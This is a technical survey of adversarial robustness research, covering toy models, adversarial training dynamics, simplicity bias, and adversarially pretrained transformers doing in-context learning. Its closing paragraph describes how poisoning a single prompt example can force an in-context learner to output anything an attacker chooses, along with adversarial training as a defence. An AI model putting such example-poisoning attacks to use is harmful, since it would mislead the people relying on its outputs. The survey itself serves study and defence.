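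Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that images are like the first case. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in several standard datasets and found that even the closest pairs were more than twice the usual attack budget apart. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was about 0.21, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. No attack within the budget can make two images of different classes identical, so some classifier labels all of these images correctly under attack. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to training methods, which produce networks that either change their output too much near the images or generalise poorly to new ones.

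This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the toy data would pass the same test. Among 50,000 examples of the 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair from opposite classes will differ by about 4 in at least one feature, far more than twice the budget of 0.06. In high dimensions, noise alone keeps a finite set of examples this far apart. Some classifier is therefore robust on all 50,000 examples, yet no classifier is both accurate and robust on new ones. The measurement rules out a conflict among the images in the dataset but not in the distribution they come from.

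The effect of extra data is more informative, because more examples can't relieve a conflict that comes from the distribution. When Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network's standard accuracy rose by 4.8 points, and its robust accuracy rose too. So at least 4.8 points of the network's lost accuracy came from limited data rather than from the distribution. Limited data also causes much of the drop in robustness on new images.

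## What training algorithms learn on toy data

For many toy distributions, theorists know the best robust rule, so they can check whether a training method finds it. The method often doesn't, even with plenty of data and a large enough model.

### Adversarial training as a game

Balcan and colleagues treat adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a trainer. The attacker chooses a change δ for every training example, moving no feature by more than ε, and the trainer chooses the weights w of a linear classifier. The attacker tries to maximise the soft-margin support vector machine's loss on the altered inputs, and the trainer tries to minimise it. This loss includes a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖₂² on the length of w. In alternating training, each side in turn makes its best response to the other's last move.

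The table below shows the resulting cycle in the running example, where the weak features have mean 0.03 and the attack budget is 0.06. If λ is at least 150, almost no margin reaches 1, so the hinge loss decreases linearly with the margin. The best weight on a feature is then the average of the feature times the label over the current training data, divided by λ.

| Round | Weak feature's average product with the label | Weight on it, times λ | Standard accuracy |
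|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 99.9% |
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| 3 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.3% |

After round 1, the classifier treats the weak features as evidence for the opposite label, so the next attack pushes them toward the correct label, raising their average to 0.09. Rounds 1 and 2 then repeat forever, and robust accuracy stays below 1% throughout.

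The features can switch at different times. If half of them had the round 1 weight and half the round 2 weight, the classifier would be right about 93% of the time on unaltered inputs, because the positive weights are three times as large as the negative ones. Balcan and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in their test on artificial data, and they say it explains why alternating training reached perfect standard accuracy there.

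### The robust equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither side can do better by changing only its own move. Balcan and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features zero weight.

In the example, the attacker at equilibrium shifts each weak feature by 0.03, half the budget. This brings the feature's average to zero, so the trainer gives it zero weight, and the attacker then gains nothing by moving it further. Using the full budget would make the feature predictive again, with the opposite sign.

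Alternating training can leave this equilibrium even if it starts there. The formula Balcan and colleagues use for the worst attack does not change a feature whose weight is zero. The next refit therefore uses the original weak feature and gives it a positive weight.

Their remedy is to minimise the attacked loss directly, so that each update accounts for how the attack will respond to the new weights. They compared this with alternating training on MNIST 0s and 1s, taking five gradient steps between attacks. With an attack budget of 64/255, direct minimisation reached about 80% robust accuracy after ten rounds, compared with 20% for alternating training. With a budget of 96/255, the figures were about 50% and 0%.

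Alternating training lost about 10 points of robust accuracy when it took two gradient steps per attack instead of one, and almost 20 when it took three. Balcan and colleagues find it surprising that the two methods do equally well with a single step, but the reason is simple for a linear classifier. The first gradient step after an attack is the same as a step on the attacked loss, because the attack is still the worst one for the current weights. Later steps use an attack computed for weights that have since changed.

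Deep networks have no exact formula for the worst attack. Their adversarial training usually takes only one training step per attack, so the toy cycle is a poor guide to how they fail. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied the same contest in CIFAR-10 networks. With a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, robust accuracy levelled off and stayed level. When the researchers cut the learning rate, robust accuracy kept rising on training images but fell on test images.

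Wang and colleagues also saved adversarial examples that had fooled the network early in training. Without the cut in step size, later versions of the network classified fewer than 25% of these correctly, but after the cut they got most of them right. They conclude that smaller steps let the network memorise the non-robust features in its training examples. A gentler cut or a stronger attacker reduced the problem. As in the toy game, the trainer does worse when it fits the current attacks too closely, but here the network memorises the attacks instead of cycling.

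### Networks that ignore most of the evidence

Explaining fragility as an overturned vote assumes that ordinary training combines every useful feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found that it does not when some features are harder to fit than others.

Shah and colleagues use data with 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly by itself. The first is linear, with values between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single cut at zero separates them. Each of the other 49 is a "5-slab" feature, whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so a classifier needs four cuts to use it. They define a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to use it with the best possible accuracy.

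To find out which features a network uses, researchers replaced some features in each test input with values drawn independently of the label. The network depends on those features if its performance drops to chance, and ignores them if its performance doesn't change.

Randomising the linear feature reduced every network's accuracy to chance, while randomising all 49 slab features left their accuracy and confidence unchanged. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on one linear and 249 slab features. Networks trained without the linear feature used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

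Here, ignoring features makes the classifier fragile. A rule that averaged predictions from all d features would withstand ℓ2 changes proportional to √d, because an attacker would have to change many predictions at once. The trained networks depend on one feature whose values lie at most 1 from the cut, so a change slightly larger than 1 can reverse any prediction. In the earlier vote models, pooling features caused the fragility.

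The results are compatible with Tsipras and colleagues' support vector machine theorem. The weak features in that theorem are all linear and equally easy to use, so a preference for simple features would not favor one over another.

### Why the simplest feature wins

Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The first feature is linear: it is +1 or −1 and matches the label. The second is a 3-slab feature that takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the remaining d − 2 are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the network classifies new inputs almost perfectly. Its weights on the linear feature are at least roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, which have hardly moved from their random starting values.

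One can see why in the symmetric case, where the slab feature is always 0 for one class and −1 or 1 equally often for the other. Its average product with the label is zero. At the start of training, which hidden units are active depends largely on noise, so the first gradient step depends mainly on each feature's average product with the label. This step raises the weights on the linear feature and leaves the slab weights almost unchanged. Once the linear feature gives every example a margin near 1, the hinge loss is almost zero, and learning the slab could barely reduce it further.

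The preference can also lower standard accuracy. In another dataset, 10% of the linear feature's values fall between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label, so a rule using only this feature can be right at most 95% of the time. Each of the other features is a 7-slab that still predicts the label perfectly. Six fully connected networks reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on test data, and fell to about 50% when Shah and colleagues randomised the linear feature. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't fix this. The networks stayed near 95% even though a perfect and more robust rule was available, whereas in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, accepting 95% accuracy makes a classifier more robust.

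Shah and colleagues found the same preference in images made by joining an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and replacing the photograph had no effect. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. In a single perturbation designed to fool another of the networks on many images, 99.3% of the perturbation budget went to the digit half. Such shared preferences would also help attacks transfer between networks.

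Neither combining several independently trained networks nor adversarial training solved the problem. Adversarial training increased the margin somewhat when there were several simple features to combine, but the networks still did not use the complex ones. Shah and colleagues caution that other training methods might do better. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the paired images again with a different method. It treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important learned features and finds that networks generally do respond to the photograph.

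The amount of data may matter too. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model a learner as choosing the shortest combined description of its rule and of the labels given that rule. In the noisy dataset, the linear feature leaves one label in ten undetermined, and each of these takes one bit to describe. Switching to a perfect slab feature therefore saves about 100 bits with 1,000 examples and 10,000 bits with 100,000. The learner should switch once this saving exceeds the extra length of the slab rule. If the linear feature is perfect, switching saves nothing, however many examples there are. Marty and colleagues report that networks followed the predicted sequence of features on a partly artificial benchmark.

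### Two-layer networks that average their clusters

Training can also combine features that a robust classifier would keep separate. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied data made of k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. Each cluster has a fixed label, and each input is a random cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise.

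In one example, the data form 16 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, eight for each label, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate. Each cluster's centre has length 100, and any two centres are about 141 apart. A two-layer network can classify these data robustly with one hidden unit per cluster. Each unit responds only if the input extends more than 50 in the direction of its cluster's centre. An attacker needs an ℓ2 change of about 50 to switch off the correct unit, and about 71 to make the network clearly favour the other label.

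A simpler rule adds the eight positive centres, subtracts the eight negative ones and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. It is just as accurate on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can use all 16 directions at once. Moving the input by 6.25 in the harmful direction along each centre adds up to 100, which cancels the whole signal. Because these directions are at right angles, the combined change has a length of only 25. In general, the length needed is √(d/k), so the rule becomes more fragile as the number of clusters grows.

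Frei and colleagues proved that trained two-layer networks share this weakness. They analysed gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Suppose the training set has at least k·(ln d)² examples, each label covers a fixed share of the clusters, and training reaches a small enough loss. The network then approaches one that labels nearly all new inputs correctly, but an input change of length proportional to √(d/k) reverses nearly all its answers. Neither a wider network nor a different starting point prevents this.

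The same change, with its sign set by the label, works on almost every input and on every network that training could approach. The toy model therefore produces attacks that transfer between networks, as well as universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a classifier on many inputs.

The proof relies on an earlier result that, in the long run, gradient flow approaches a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. But small weights don't guarantee that the inputs are far from the decision boundary. In the 16-cluster example, when both networks output ±1 at the cluster centres and each layer is scaled to keep the weights small, half the sum of squared weights and thresholds is about 0.06 for the network that averages the clusters and 16 for the robust one, mostly because of its thresholds.

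Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, had proved a similar result for training points nearly at right angles to one another. That condition limits the training set to fewer points than dimensions. The cluster model allows much larger training sets and covers attacks on new inputs. Frei and colleagues did not test it with experiments.

### Separating the clusters with finer labels

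Li, Pan and colleagues' *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies a network with a fixed output layer and very small initial weights, trained by ordinary gradient descent for a finite number of steps. Every hidden unit that votes for the positive label ends up close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and the negative units do the same with the negative centres. This confirms, in a slightly different setting, a conjecture from Min and Vidal's *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024).

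The theorem requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k^10, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that would be ten billion dimensions if the constant factor were 1. Li and colleagues say that weaker conditions may be enough, and they observed the same averaging in an experiment with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions.

Training a network to predict each example's cluster can prevent the averaging. Li and colleagues proved that such a network learns a separate direction for each cluster. Subtracting its total probability for the negative clusters from its total for the positive ones gives a two-class classifier that resists changes of size proportional to √d, the best possible order. Cluster labels don't guarantee this result, because Li and colleagues also constructed a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but mixes their directions and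 remains fragile. The remedy also depends on which solution gradient descent finds.

In a test on photographs, researchers merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They attached a small two-layer network to a pretrained image network and compared the small network's weights with the average internal features of each class. After training on the two-group labels, the weights for each group aligned about equally with all five of its classes. After training on the ten original labels, the weights mostly aligned with a single class.

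Li and colleagues also trained full image networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On both datasets, networks trained with all ten labels resisted ℓ2 attacks on the two-group task better than networks trained with only two. This fits the theory, but ten labels also carry more information than two, so less averaging may not explain all of the extra robustness.

Min and Vidal suggest changing the network's activation function (the rule each hidden unit applies to its total input) instead of the labels. They conjecture that training can then align each unit with a single cluster, and they prove that a network aligned this way would be much more robust.

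Even training that converges to the most robust rule can take impractically long to get close to it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two hidden units trained on two points, −1 and +1. Gradient descent approaches the most robust boundary, which is at zero, but for almost every initialization the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/ln(t) after t steps. Halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million steps, and halving it again takes about a trillion.

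### When attacks in training strengthen a spurious feature

A rule can resist small perturbations and still fail when the data change. For instance, if most waterbirds in a set of photographs appear against water, a classifier trained on them can learn to use the background. It will then do badly on waterbirds photographed on land. The background is a spurious feature, and the bird itself is the core feature.

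*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses a toy model with two Gaussian features. The core feature is centred at μ₁ for one class and −μ₁ for the other. The spurious feature is centred at μ₂ or −μ₂, and is on the same side as the label with probability ζ. The test data are balanced, so there the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

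To make the analysis tractable, they replaced adversarial training with a two-stage version. They trained a linear classifier, attacked its training data once and trained a second classifier on the result. They found that

- ℓ2 attacks generally made the second classifier less accurate on the balanced data
- ℓ∞ attacks often made it more accurate when ζ was moderate
- when ζ was close to 1, ℓ∞ attacks helped if the core feature separated the classes better, and hurt if the spurious feature did.

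A simplified version with least-squares classifiers shows the same pattern. Suppose both features have standard deviation 1 around their centres. The average product of the spurious feature and the label is (2ζ − 1)μ₂, and the average for the core feature is μ₁. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts the same ε from both averages, so it removes a larger proportion of the smaller one. The classifier trained on attacked data therefore relies less on the spurious feature than the one trained on clean data exactly when (2ζ − 1)μ₂ is below μ₁.

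An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The spurious feature varies more within each class because it sometimes points to the wrong class, so the first classifier gives it less weight relative to its average. The attack therefore removes a smaller proportion of the spurious signal than of the core signal, and the second classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

The table gives the second classifier's accuracy on balanced data in this simplified version, under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.2 and an ℓ2 attack of size 0.2 × √2.

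| μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | ζ | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 82.5% | 83.0% | 81.7% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 67.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 88.8% | 89.6% | 88.5% |

The effects are small compared with the damage from the spurious correlation. In the second row, an ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by one point, while raising ζ from 0.70 to 0.95 lowers it by about fifteen.

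Wang and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial data with two features and found similar patterns when they renewed the attack at every training step. They did not test photographs, for which it is hard to measure how well the core and spurious features separate the classes. Someone training an image classifier therefore can't yet use the result to predict whether an ℓ∞ attack will help.

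### The gap between the best rule and the learned one

These studies show that training can miss the robust rule by using too many features or too few. Alternating training keeps weak features that the robust rule would drop, while networks trained on slabs drop features that the rule would use. Two-layer networks merge clusters that the rule would keep separate. To predict what a network will learn, one therefore needs to know which features are predictive, how easily the network can fit each one, which distinctions the labels make and how training responds to attacks.

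Low robust accuracy after training is also weak evidence that the data force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In the slab and cluster models, some rule is both accurate and robust, but even wider networks fail to learn it. The remedy depends on the cause. Finer labels help with clusters, and a loss that accounts for the attack helps with cycling, but adversarial training leaves the slab features unused.

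## Transformers that learn a toy task from examples in the prompt

The training methods described so far learn one task at a time, so anyone who wants a robust classifier for a new task has to repeat adversarial training. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can instead learn a task from its prompt, which lists some labelled examples followed by an unlabelled input called the query. The network predicts the query's label without changing its weights, a process called in-context learning. If a developer adversarially trained one transformer on many tasks, other people might get robust classifiers for new tasks just by supplying unattacked examples.

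In *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) tested this idea on toy tasks, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

### How one layer turns examples into a classifier

A transformer's attention mechanism scores each example against the query and adds up the examples' contributions in proportion to their scores. Most transformers first pass the scores through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Theorists often leave this step out, which gives linear attention. With one layer of it, the prediction is the average over the examples of

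(value of the example) × (score of the example against the query).

The value is a weighted sum of the example's features and label. To compute the score, the model multiplies each of the example's numbers by each of the query's features and takes a weighted sum of the products. Pretraining sets the weights in both sums. For a given prompt, the result is a linear classifier of the query, with weights w that can depend on the examples.

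Kumano and colleagues pretrain this model on d tasks with d features each. In task c, feature c equals the label y. Every other feature is a random number between 0 and λ if y = +1, and between −λ and 0 if y = −1. With d = 100 and λ = 0.1, one feature is ±1 and the other 99 average ±0.05. Unlike the weak features in earlier models, each small feature always has the same sign as the label, so it is fragile only because of its size.

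A classifier that uses only feature c is robust on task c but fragile on all the others. A simple nonlinear rule handles every task by finding the feature with the largest absolute value and predicting its sign. This rule needs no examples and withstands any ℓ∞ attack with a budget below ½.

### What pretraining produces

Pretraining maximises the model's average margin under the worst attack, and the attacker can change only the query. The model's weights must all lie between 0 and 1. Kumano and colleagues found the exact solution for three cases.

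When the model is pretrained without an attack, every weight is 1. The value of an example is then the sum of its label and features, and its score is that sum times the sum of the query's features. The prediction is the sum of the query's features multiplied by an average of squares, and that average can't be negative. So the model takes an equal-weight vote of the query's features, and the examples don't affect its answer. With 100 features, training against an attack budget of up to 0.058 gives the same model.

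The second case is a budget of exactly 0.0595, the average size of the features' means, at which the equal-weight vote has an expected margin of zero. The score now becomes the dot product of the example and the query, which measures their similarity. This gives the query's features the weights

w_i = average over the examples of (y + x_1 + … + x_d)·x_i.

With many examples in the prompt, the large feature gets a weight of about 6.95 and each small one about 0.35. The expected margin stays positive up to an attack budget of about 0.21. The model learns which feature is large in a new task from these examples, not from pretraining.

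In the third case, the budget is at least

λ/2 + 3(2−λ) / (2(d−1)λ² + 6)

and every weight is zero, so the model always outputs zero. With λ = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.76 for 100 features and 0.08 for 10,000. Above it, no one-layer model with weights in the allowed range has a positive average margin, even though the largest-feature rule still works for any budget below ½. One layer can give the small features small weights, but it can't drop them without knowing in advance which feature is the large one. With 9,999 small features, the attacks on them add up.

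Such models, trained by gradient descent with 20 and 100 features, had weights that matched the theory in all three cases. The theorem does not cover budgets between the second and third cases.

### Guarantees on new tasks

The new tasks can have several large features with means around α, many small ones with means around β, and some that carry no information about the label. The informative features can be correlated with each other, as long as few of them have a negative total covariance with the rest. They must all correlate positively with the label. One can ensure this by using the examples to find the features that correlate negatively and reversing their signs.

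If we ignore noise, the normal model gives every feature the same weight, so a large feature adds α to the margin and a small one adds β. The adversarially pretrained model weights each feature roughly by its mean, so a large feature adds α² and a small one adds β². The attack lowers the normal model's margin by ε per feature, but lowers the adversarially pretrained model's margin by only εα per large feature and εβ per small one.

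With α = 160/255, β = 8/255 and a budget of 2β, the normal model's expected margin becomes negative once there are more than 18 small features for each large one. For the adversarially pretrained model, the threshold is 360. Kumano and colleagues give thresholds of 20 and 400 for a budget of about β, ignoring constant factors.

Irrelevant features widen the gap between the normal model and the adversarially pretrained one. The top-left pixel in MNIST is always black, so it provides no information about the digit, but the normal model gives it full weight and an attacker can use it. The adversarially pretrained model gives it no weight, because its product with anything else in the examples is zero.

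These guarantees concern the expected margin, which can be positive even when accuracy is low. For example, a classifier with a margin of +10 on a fifth of inputs and −1 on the rest has an average margin of +1.2 but is right only 20% of the time.

The single-task trade-off between accuracy and robustness also carries over. Suppose one feature of size 1 is right 95% of the time and 50 features of size 0.1 are always right. In the normal model, the small features outvote the large one, so the model is always right on unaltered queries. Given many examples, the adversarially pretrained model follows the large feature and is right 95% of the time.

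Kumano and colleagues also proved that the adversarially pretrained model can need more examples than the normal model to be accurate on unaltered queries. If the large feature predicts the label barely better than chance, a short prompt can make it seem to point the wrong way. The comparison is a little unfair because the normal model combines the features in the same way whatever the examples are. It would have to learn which way each feature points if the theorem didn't assume that the features were already aligned.

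For the same reason, putting attacked examples in the prompt does not make the normal model robust. Fine-tuning, which updates some of a model's weights on the new task, can undo the benefits of adversarial pretraining. In this model, retraining the value weights on clean data preserves robustness, but retraining the score weights restores the equal-weight vote.

### Tests with the predicted weights

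Kumano and colleagues then tested the two models on every pair of classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used the weights that the theorem predicts instead of pretraining on images, and supplied all the training images of the two classes as examples.

| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Normal: standard | Normal: robust | Adversarial: standard | Adversarial: robust |
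|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 94% | 4% | 93% | 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 91% | 20% | 89% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 68% | 21% | 64% | 34% |

The MNIST result is impressive for weights derived from artificial data. The CIFAR-10 result is worse than it looks, because a two-class classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% robust accuracy. The attack budget is about three times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and few of the features are strong enough to withstand it. On average, about 151 of the 784 pixels in MNIST have a mean product with the label above 0.1, compared with about 24 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Real features also weaken gradually from strongest to weakest, whereas the theory assumes a clean split into large and small.

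### Rotated Gaussian clouds

In October 2026, Kumano published a more general analysis, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. It covers models with several layers and features of any scale, and its guarantees apply directly to robust accuracy.

Every task randomly rotates or reflects the same two Gaussian clouds, which are centred at μ and −μ and have covariance matrix Σ. The model has to infer the clouds' orientation from the examples. An attacker can move the query by a limited ℓ2 distance, which is too small to cancel μ completely.

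If the features are independent before the rotation, the robust Bayes-optimal classifier gives feature i the weight

μ_i / (σ_i² + τ),

where σ_i² is the feature's variance and τ grows with the attack budget. Without an attack, τ is zero and this is the ordinary Bayes-optimal rule for stretched clouds. As τ grows, differences in variance matter less and the weights become nearly proportional to the means.

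The two stretched features in the model of Ilyas and colleagues have means 2 and 0.3 and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. For a budget of 0.5, τ is about 0.26 and the weights are 1.59 and 1.13, almost the same ratio as the weights from their robust training.

### Why depth helps

In the proof's construction, one layer can average the examples, each multiplied by its label, which gives weights proportional to μ. Each further layer can multiply by the features' covariance matrix Σ once more, so two layers can produce any combination of μ and Σμ, three can add Σ²μ, and so on. In the two-feature example, μ is (2, 0.3) and Σμ is (2, 0.003). The combination 3.78μ − 2.99Σμ gives (1.59, 1.13), the best robust weights. These give the right answer 94.5% of the time under the attack, compared with 93.8% for weights proportional to μ, which are all that one layer can produce.

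For the general case, let r be the number of distinct variances among the directions in which μ is not zero. Kumano proved that r layers are enough for one set of model weights to approach the best robust accuracy on every task in the family as the number of examples grows. Fewer layers may be enough, since a two-layer model came close to the optimum in a simulation with r = 10. This is probably because the best weights vary smoothly with the variance, so a simple combination can approximate them.

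### How many tasks and examples

Adversarial pretraining finds such weights if it reaches the minimum of its loss. With T pretraining tasks and N examples per prompt, the model's robust error exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times

1/√T + 1/N,

with any chosen probability below 1, though a higher probability needs a larger constant. More tasks teach the model how to use examples, and more examples tell it about the current task, so a large number of one can't make up for too few of the other. The second term shrinks as 1/N, faster than the usual 1/√N, because near the best rule the extra error is proportional to the square of the error in the weights.

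The constant depends on the number of features, the clouds, the attack and the depth, so a developer can't use the bound alone to work out how many tasks to collect. Gradient descent might also fail to reach the minimum. Kumano showed that gradient flow reaches it in a two-layer model with r at most 2, if training adjusts only the last layer's score weights and those weights stay within a fixed limit.

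### Why normal pretraining falls short

With unlimited tasks and examples, a normally pretrained model that is deep enough learns to compute the most accurate rule for unaltered queries, which has weights μ_i/σ_i². If r is 2 or more, these weights point in a different direction from the robust weights, so the gap in robust accuracy remains even with unlimited data. For the same reason, the adversarially pretrained model still has somewhat lower standard accuracy.

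The exception is r = 1, when all the directions that carry signal have the same variance. Dividing every mean by σ² + τ instead of σ² then changes only the length of the weight vector, so the classifier, which uses only the sign of w·x, gives the same answers. The most accurate rule is therefore also the most robust, and normal pretraining finds it. This depends on the attack being limited in ℓ2 norm, because under an ℓ∞ attack the best robust rule drops features with small means even when all the variances are equal.

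Kumano simulated tasks with 100 features, ten of which carry signal, each with a different variance. The table gives the average results of ten-layer models pretrained on 1,000 tasks, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The last row follows from the formulas above.

| Examples in the prompt | Normal: standard | Normal: robust | Adversarial: standard | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
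| 50 | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.4% | 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |
| Optimal rule for each goal | 99.3% | 5.4% | 94.3% | 77.8% |

The adversarially pretrained models nearly reach the optimum. The normally pretrained models are much more robust than the rule they are approaching, although their robust accuracy varied a lot between runs. Gaining the last point of standard accuracy would lower their robust accuracy by about 40 points.

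### One example or the square root of d

The gap between needing one example and needing on the order of √d examples, already known for training sets, also applies to examples in a prompt. Kumano proved this for large d, when the goal is to bring the error within a fixed distance of the lowest possible. The lower bound holds for linear transformers of any depth.

For example, let each of 10,000 features have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so that each cloud's centre is 100 from the origin. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 98 leaves a margin of 2 standard deviations for someone who knows μ, which gives 97.7% robust accuracy. A model that averages N examples gets weights that point slightly away from μ, which lowers the margin by about 50/N standard deviations.

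| Examples averaged | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100% | about 0% |
| 25 | about 100% | 52% |
| 100 | about 100% | 93% |
| 400 | about 100% | 97% |

The theorem assumes that the attack removes nearly all the signal, as it does here. With a budget of 50 instead of 98, a single example would give almost perfect robust accuracy. So the √d requirement applies to attacks close to the limit of what any classifier could withstand, and far fewer examples can be enough against milder attacks.

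### Six-layer models on photographs

Kumano pretrained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on photographs to see whether the benefit extends beyond linear attention. In each task, the model had to distinguish two classes using 50 examples of each, and the test classes did not appear in pretraining. The models received each photograph as a few hundred numbers from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.

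| Photographs | Pretraining | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | Normal | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Normal | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |

On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy by 38.6 points and lowered standard accuracy by 3.4 points. This is the best evidence so far that robustness can carry over to unfamiliar classes without further adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, the model lost more than 10 points of standard accuracy and ended up barely above the 50% that always giving the same answer would get. The attack had an ℓ2 budget of about 2.3, which is equivalent to changing each of the 12,288 numbers in a 64 × 64 colour image by about 0.02.

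### What the guarantees assume

All tasks in Kumano's theory share the same μ and Σ, so a new task differs from the pretraining tasks only in its orientation. Kumano proposes next studying tasks with different means or covariances, and data that are not Gaussian. The experiments are also far smaller than the pretraining of current commercial models, and whether the approach would be useful at that scale is unknown. Both papers suggest that large companies could pay for the adversarial pretraining and recover the cost through licences or fees.

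Both also assume that the attacker leaves the examples alone. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied an attacker who changes them, in tasks where the model predicts a number instead of a class. They proved that replacing a single example can force a normally trained one-layer linear model to give any output the attacker chooses. The prediction is a sum of one term per example, each proportional to that example's label, so an example with an extreme enough label outweighs all the others. Larger transformers with softmax attention were vulnerable too. Adversarial training made them more robust, even when the attacker changed more examples than in training.
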